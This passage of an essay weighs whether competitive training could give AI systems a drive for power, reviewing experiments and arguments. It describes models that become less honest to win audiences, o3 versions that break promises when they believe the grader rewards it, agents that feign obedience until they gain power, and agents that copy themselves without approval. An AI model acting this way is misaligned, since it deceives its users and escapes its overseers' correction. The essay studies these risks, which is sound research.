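where $B_t$ is the same measure for the partner. The sum is the agent's own record in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term.

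Suppose that giving up some coins makes the agent's result worse by 1 and its partner's better by 3, and that $\beta\gamma$ is 1. If earlier rounds went well for the agent, with a record of +2, the total for this action is $-1+3\times2=5$, and the action becomes more likely. If they went badly, with a record of −2, the total is $-1-3\times2=-7$, and the action becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous to partners who have treated it well and to hold back from others.

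The average scores per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| Agent and partner | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Unconditional cooperators did very well together and badly against greedy agents. The agents trained by Advantage Alignment mostly cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy ones, though they took some advantage of partners that never retaliated. When the researchers trained a new agent to maximize its own score against an Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate too, because greedy play no longer scored higher.

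The method isn't fully reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behavior, and a model from another family, Olmo, collapsed into producing malformed text under the same settings. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, which competing companies would be unlikely to share.

The greedy agents may not have wanted to come out ahead of their partners, since demanding all the coins also earned them more points. Researchers could separate the two motives by letting agents give up some of their own points to destroy some of their partner's. The agents had not learned about this option in training, so an agent that cared only about its own points would not use it.

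### Competing for an audience

Companies and campaigns can compete for customers and votes without dealing with each other directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether training a model to succeed in this kind of competition makes it less honest. They used a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with eight billion parameters, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source in every task.

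For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, given short biographies, played an audience of twenty people who commented on the messages and chose between them. In the simpler method, the researchers trained the model to produce the message that most of the audience preferred. In the second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

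GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for five kinds of problem. With text feedback, the rates changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Relative change | Llama, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% to 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% to 2.60% | +14% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.69% to 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% to 24.97% | +8% |
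| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% to 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% to 6.41% | +26% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% to 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% to 1.37% | +40% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% to 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% to 5.53% | −29% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative changes, which make the effect look bigger than it was. The 189% rise in Qwen's disinformation amounts to about 32 more posts in a test set of 1,024, and the 40% rise in its misleading sales pitches amounts to about four more pitches. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by almost a third, although its posts had become slightly more popular.

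Success and dishonesty are also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Training increased Qwen's misrepresentation in sales even though its trained pitches beat the untrained ones only 50.5% of the time. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation increased again. But averaged across the two models and both training methods, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

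A message counted as disinformation if it included any number or quantitative claim that was not in its source, whether or not the claim was false. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. That is a serious error in a news report, but it could come from carelessness as easily as from a strategy to win attention.

A more basic problem is that it is unclear whether competition made the models in the experiment less honest or whether any training to persuade would have done the same. The rival message came from the same model, working from the same source. Neither writer could respond to the other's message or harm the other. Choosing the better of two drafts is also a common way to train a model to please people, with or without a market.

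El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones and with each other. A control for the effect of competition would show the audience each message on its own, ask how likely they were to buy the product or vote for the candidate, and train the model on the messages with the highest ratings. If dishonesty rose just as much, the comparison with a rival would have added nothing to the increase. Another control would train the model on one of its two drafts chosen at random, to check whether extra training on its own writing makes it sloppier.

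Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56% of the time, so a company would have a reason to use this kind of training. But none of the five checks tests for dominance, such as whether a model threatens anyone, tries to control others or cares about its rank. A speech that promises to "fight for the people" is aggressive on behalf of a candidate, and the model that wrote it gains no power from the election.

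### Testing outside the game

El and Zou tested their models on new examples of the same three tasks, and Piche and colleagues tested theirs in the games used for training. A drive for power would also have to appear in settings that have little in common with the training. Looking for one there is reasonable because the reasoning habits in *SPIRAL* spread to mathematics. El and Zou also cite Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it harmful or deceptive in situations well beyond those examples.

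Researchers could start by training copies of one model on Trust-and-Split, one of Piche and colleagues' games. They could reward some copies for their own score, some for the combined score, and some for their own score minus their partner's. Only the last reward would directly favour harming the partner. Another group could receive the same amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, because reinforcement learning can make models seek reward even when they have no rivals.

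All the copies would then face identical tasks without coins or cards. They might share a computing budget with another agent, or decide whether to pass on information that would let a colleague take the credit. The prompts could not mention rivals or seniority, since a few words about rank halved GPT-4.1-nano's deference in Barkett's experiment. If the copies trained on relative scores took more of the budget, the researchers could make the extra computing useless, as with the delivery robots' batteries, and see whether the copies still found new ways to take it. If they did, that would be much better evidence of a drive than winning at Werewolf, however often they won.

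## The argument from competitive training to power-seeking AI

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun would expect such a test to find nothing. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors, whose intelligence helped them gain rank and so have more offspring. But they see intelligence as only a means, like horns, which help an animal win fights without making it want to fight. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they needed no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

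Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Their main evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them.

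The elephants do suggest that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal domineering. They also suggest what might, since the males are competing for something that only winners get. The reassurance therefore depends on AI systems never having gone through anything similar, and by 2019 some of the best-known ones, such as AlphaStar, were already learning by competition. An argument for the opposite conclusion needs five premises:

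1. Competitive training rewards agents for gaining an advantage over others.
2. It gives them a motive to gain that advantage, and not merely tactics that work in the game.
3. The motive extends from opponents in training to people, and from points to real resources.
4. It survives the later training that makes a system helpful and obedient.
5. Training of this kind shapes the AI systems that are powerful enough for the motive to matter.

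If all five premises are true, some powerful AI systems will want power over people for its own sake. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together a 17% chance. At 90% each, that rises to 59%. Even if the argument is wrong, AI isn't necessarily safe, because a system trained without rivals could still seek power as a means to another goal.

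### What competition rewards

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described the kind of training this argument concerns in *Multi-agent safety* (2020). A group of agents lives in a simulated world, and each gets a reward for gathering virtual food. To gather more, the agents might work out the world's physics, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. As each agent improves, the others face a harder problem, so nobody has to design a series of harder tasks. Ngo took this seriously as a route to general intelligence because human evolution had worked in a similar way.

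In that world, an advantage over others is useful only because food that one agent takes is gone for the rest. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that the incentive to gain an advantage is more direct when selection favours whichever agent scores highest. Experiments support the basic point. Small agents learned to shoot their rivals when apples were scarce, and language models learned to demand every coin when training rewarded each for its own score.

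But competition also rewards other things. The physics and communication in Ngo's example are useful skills that involve no power over anyone. The six agents that played Chicken learned to submit as often as they learned to threaten.

Designers can also change what competition rewards. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their absolute performance, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They would also remove games like Chicken, which reward toughness. They acknowledge that developers will sometimes want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour, so someone has to work out when punishment counts as spite. They also acknowledge that developers are unlikely to adopt changes that make their systems noticeably less capable.

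Many training environments therefore reward taking from others, but plenty don't, and the people who build them can usually tell which is which.

### From winning to wanting to win

Ngo predicted that the reward function would not directly encourage the most interesting behaviour of agents trained this way. Much of the pressure on them would come from each other. If amassing resources and building coalitions helped in nearly every situation, training would repeatedly reinforce both, and they might become core motivations for the agents.

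In a footnote, Ngo distinguishes this argument from the similar idea of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence starts with an agent that already has goals and concludes that certain things, such as resources, would help it achieve them, while Ngo's concerns how training gives an agent its goals. The difference would show once power stopped being useful, as in the test with the delivery robots' batteries.

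Macé and colleagues are more specific about how a motive might form, and describe four routes to spite. In the first, spite is a commitment device, like the visible taste for fighting in the hawk-dove game. In the second, spite is a direct proxy for reward. Where harming others raises an agent's score, wanting to harm them is a simple way to score well, even if nobody else reacts to it.

Their third route needs no competition. A model that learns by imitating people, some of whom retaliate even when it does them no good, may acquire the wish to retaliate along with the behaviour. The fourth is a failure of generalisation, in which a motive extends beyond the conditions that produced it. A possible example is human vengeance, which probably evolved to deter people from doing harm. The research that Macé and colleagues review suggests that people don't consciously weigh deterrence when they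 take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests why training might leave such a motive uncorrected. With the payoffs used earlier, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and an agent that betrays a cooperator gets 5. A betrayal gains 2 points at once, and each round of punishment afterwards takes 2 away, so two rounds are enough to deter a patient agent. An agent that would punish forever also deters its partner, and as long as neither defects, both kinds of agent earn 3 points a round. Because the punishment never happens, training can't select for the milder kind.

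In real training, agents explore, so they sometimes defect by accident, and an agent that never forgave a defection would do worse as a result. The example fits best late in training, when these accidents are rare.

Even so, agents can often succeed with a tactic alone. A habit explains the small agents' behaviour at least as well as a motive does. Training can reinforce a useful attack within the same game, so an inner desire to win is less necessary than it was in evolution.

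*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) offers a way to describe an agent that falls between the two. A dog that learns to sit for a treat already wants treats, but a chatbot has no prior stake in the reward its developers designed, and that reward ends with training. The chatbot is left with an "emulated stake", a learned tendency to act as though pleasing the user mattered, without the wish to fit in or the fear of losing someone's affection that usually lies behind such behaviour in people. The same holds for agents trained together, except that they change each other's rewards during training. An agent trained through competition might likewise act as though rank mattered to it. Whether its stake is emulated may make no practical difference to someone on the receiving end, but it matters a good deal for predicting the agent's behaviour, since an agent with an emulated stake might look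 for new routes to rank or use only the ones it learned.

An unrewarded trait can spread through training by accompanying good answers, but Soubki and colleagues found in a simple simulation that it cannot do so if no answer displays it to begin with. An agent that starts from random behaviour would therefore first have to develop a motive to dominate by chance. Language models are more likely to display one from the start, because their training text describes people who want power.

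Varied training makes a motive more plausible, and Macé and colleagues add that an intrinsic desire to punish may be simpler for a network to represent than a calculation of when punishment is worthwhile. But they observe that vengefulness is ubiquitous in humans, while a general, unconditional wish to harm others is rare. If evolution in competitive groups mostly produced conditional motives, competitive training seems more likely to produce an agent that retaliates too harshly than one that wants to rule.

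### From opponents in a game to people and real resources

Even if an agent acquires a motive to beat its opponents in a game over virtual apples, it might not compete with people for electricity. Whether it does depends on which features of the training situation the agent learned to respond to.

A study of small agents gives some idea of how this works. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained the agents to walk through mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects, trying 276 pairs. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but giving each object a single score was enough to predict which one an agent would reach first more often in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Agents tended to choose objects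 that resembled their original goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

A red cross is equally red and cross-shaped, so the networks' biases determined whether they judged similarity by color or by shape. By analogy, an agent that learned to take resources from rivals might treat as a rival anything that holds resources, only things that fight back, or only other players of that game. Its developers might not know which until they tested it in a new environment.

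The most relevant evidence from large models concerns a different motive, pleasing the grader. A grader is the automated process that usually scores a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A model trained this way might learn to please the grader or to do what its users want. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

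*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have worked less well, because models often suspect that such a statement is a test.

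Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it turned out to need. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

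The effect extended beyond promises to another experiment, in which the documents described opposite preferences about trivial matters of coding style, such as two ways of writing a loop. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their response to users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little when no grader was involved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, includes an isolated example from a late version of the model. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

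Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The shift changed much less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not occur in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Two models are too few to tell whether Olmo's training was too short or too different from o3's to produce it, or whether the original result depended on details of OpenAI's run.

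If training makes a model care about its grader, a likely reason is that the grader is the one thing all the tasks have in common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread in training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose 10,000 training steps are split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind gets 1,000 steps of practice. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 10, while a strategy that works everywhere gets all 10,000 in both cases.

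The same reasoning could apply to power. *Physics of RL*, whose toy model gives a similar result about variety, notes that much of the discussion would apply equally well to power-seeking as a means, provided that it helps in enough of the training. That condition is demanding. Every task has a grader, so every task can give practice in reward-seeking, but a mathematics problem has no rivals to outmanoeuvre or resources to hoard. If one task in ten involved contested resources, power-seeking would get 1,000 steps of practice while reward-seeking got 10,000. The share would be larger for an agent that mostly runs long projects with budgets and permissions, and larger still in training made up of games against other agents.

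Commenters on the essay raised objections that apply to both motives. One pointed out that a network is unlikely to learn a strategy that mostly relies on skills it needs for each task anyway, because learning the strategy takes additional effort. The same commenter added that arithmetic generalises very well and is not reward-seeking. A trait that works across all tasks is more likely to spread, but that doesn't make it harmful.

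The o3 results therefore support one part of the argument, that a tendency acquired in training can extend to new situations and override what people want. They do not show a drive for power. When the late model believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. A model that does what it believes its grader rewards should also hand over control if it believes graders reward that. Højmark and colleagues did not set out to study training against rivals, so their results can't show what competition would add.

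Højmark and colleagues note that a model could seek a grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect another objective, such as gaining influence later. Their method cannot tell the two apart. One could adapt it by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward giving away spare computing power, and another copy that they reward keeping it. If the first copy gave it away and the second kept it, the researchers would have found reward-seeking again. If both kept it, that would suggest a motive to have the computing power itself. But a model willing to wait for power would also give it away while a grader was watching, so a decisive test would need a situation that the model believed nobody would ever grade.

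A model that cares only about reward could in theory try to take over the process that produces it. It would then seek power over people as a means to reward, which is the worry Bostrom raised. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions against treating reward as the only motive a model might have. If models that care about reward are plausible, so are models with similar motives, and these motives carry different risks. A motive to gain influence could be one of them, but showing that it is plausible would require separate evidence.

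### Can later training remove the motive?

After competitive training, developers train a system further on the work they want it to do before releasing it. In Ngo's example, an agent comes to value amassing resources because this is reliably useful in its simulated world. Developers then train it to act as a chief executive that does not hoard resources for itself.

The agent might either drop the old goal or keep it and realise that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Both agents would look like good chief executives. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while the first means removing a goal that a very long period of training had reinforced.

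The pretence is harder than the number of inferences suggests. The agent has to know that it is in training, care about what happens long afterwards, expect to escape correction eventually, and behave well consistently until then. Until it can do all this, acting on the old goal will sometimes reduce its reward, and training will push against the goal. If the agent learns to plan this far ahead only after further training has weakened the goal, there may be little of it left to protect.

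Macé and colleagues describe what would have to happen for an early motive to last. The agent starts with rough motives that help it earn reward, and at some point these settle into a fairly coherent goal. By then, the agent understands its training well enough to comply with it for the sake of that goal. This assumes that the result of training depends heavily on the order of events. If it depends only on what the final training rewards and on which solutions are easiest for networks to learn, an early period of competition might have little lasting effect. Macé and colleagues don't know which is closer to the truth.

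There is now some evidence that the order of training matters in small networks. Brown and Young trained 12 agents to pursue one object each, then trained copies of them to pursue a second. Each stage lasted three million steps. After the second stage, the resulting 96 agents still valued features of their first goal, including features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agents valued that feature more strongly, and valued the second goal's new features much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

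Those agents weren't penalized for keeping their first goal, though, because the second set of mazes contained only the new object. A tougher test would put the old object in the new mazes as a distraction. Each step in these mazes subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 1, so a five-step detour would cancel half the reward for reaching the goal. Brown and Young did train more agents with distracting objects, but mainly to test a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. Their results on persistence show that a goal can survive later training that doesn't penalize it, but are weaker evidence about whether it would survive training that does.

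Ngo's own proposal was to oppose it directly by adding human instructions to the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. These instructions would often conflict with the agents' existing motives. For example, an agent that had learned to stockpile food might be told to give it all away. If the instructions conflicted with every other motive often enough, following them would be the only reliable way to earn reward. They could even be instructions that nobody would want a real system to follow, since their purpose would be to teach obedience in general.

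People who replied to the essay pointed out several ways this could go wrong. One commenter imagined ordering a crowd of simulated agents to jump and selecting those that stayed off the ground longest, which would produce agents that leap off cliffs or climb trees. Agents might also obey only because disobedience gets them killed, and stop once they leave the simulation and the threat disappears. If agents obey a voice from the sky, any agent could climb a tree and shout "bring food", so the survivors would be those that distrust any instruction that isn't in the exact format they are used to.

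Another commenter objected that if the future chief executive in Ngo's example finds it easier to pretend than to change, so will an agent in obedience training. The agent could learn to value obedience only as a good way to stay alive and keep its resources. Ngo accepted the concern but hoped that timing would make a large difference. The chief executive's training might begin when 99% of all training was over, whereas obedience training could begin after 20%, before other motives were fixed. Instructions can also target particular motives, which is much harder to arrange while running a company.

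Brown and Young's results give some support to Ngo's hope about timing, because an agent that learned obedience early should tend to keep it. They also suggest a problem for the argument as it applies to language models, which learn first from human writing and usually get some training as helpful assistants before anyone has them compete. If early values persist and get in the way of later ones, competitive training would be less likely to give these models a competitive motive.

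Later training could fail to correct a reward-seeking model even if the model has no long-term plot. If the model correctly guesses what its grader wants, it will score high on tests of honesty, so further training has nothing to correct. Training against bad behaviour may only teach the model where graders look for it. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming, or hiding one's real aims, in controlled tests of several leading models, and developed an early method for reducing it. According to Højmark and colleagues, the alignment training that Bronson Schoen and colleagues studied that year carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

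An agent that seeks power and also cares about looking good to its grader would be harder to deal with than one with only a crude drive for power, which would lose reward for grabbing things openly. Competitive games that reward bluffing could help produce the skill at deception that such an agent needs, but so could any training that rewards appearing to succeed as much as succeeding.

### Natural selection or breeding?

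This argument matters little if competition shapes only game-playing agents. When Ngo wrote, a large simulated world full of rivals looked like a plausible way to build general intelligence. Developers have instead built the strongest systems from language models, though Ngo said that GPT-3 came closest at the time to the pattern of long general training followed by a little specialisation. Developers now also use self-play to train language models, mostly as practice for reasoning. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much they use it.

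Competition could also act on AI systems after training, or between one generation of systems and the next. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, inherited traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and some get far more use than others. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will hand more decisions to whichever systems perform best. Hendrycks expected this to favour systems that deceive, gain power and pursue their own interests, since selfish variants usually outcompete altruistic ones.

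The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent planners direct it. Domestication is a closer comparison. People turned wolves into sheepdogs by keeping the docile animals, rather than the winners of fights. Developers and customers choose AI systems in a similar way, so even a fiercely competitive market could favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

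The comparison with breeding fits current AI systems better than Hendrycks's account does. People decide which models to train, copy and retire, and a model that disobeyed its customers would lose them. But breeders select for whatever traits they want, including aggression in fighting cocks, and a company might want an AI negotiator that other companies' negotiators are afraid to cross. Macé and colleagues discuss a version of this problem. Making an AI less spiteful could backfire, because opponents who believed it was less spiteful might offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because opponents often won't know how spiteful a system is, but a buyer who expected a larger effect would pay for a tougher system.

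Breeders can also select only on what they see. A farmer who judged dogs solely by how they behaved in front of him would end up with some that were gentle only when a farmer was present. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that AI developers face this problem in practice. El and Zou's persuasive but slightly less accurate models indicate a similar problem in markets, where customers reward what appeals to them and may not find out about the rest.

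Lewis Hammond and colleagues' report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists selection pressures as one of seven factors that could make groups of AI systems dangerous. Under this factor it includes both dispositions that competition favours and those that models pick up from human data. On this view, a developer doesn't have to settle whether AI development is truly Darwinian. They can ask the narrower question of who or what decides whether a particular system gets more copies, more use or more computing power, and what the system has to do to get them.

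At present, a person or a company nearly always decides which AI agents are copied. That would change if agents could earn money, rent their own computers and start new copies of themselves without anyone's approval. Agents that kept computing power would then leave more copies than agents that gave it back, whether they kept it out of habit, as a means to another goal or because they had a drive to keep it. No later round of training would correct them.
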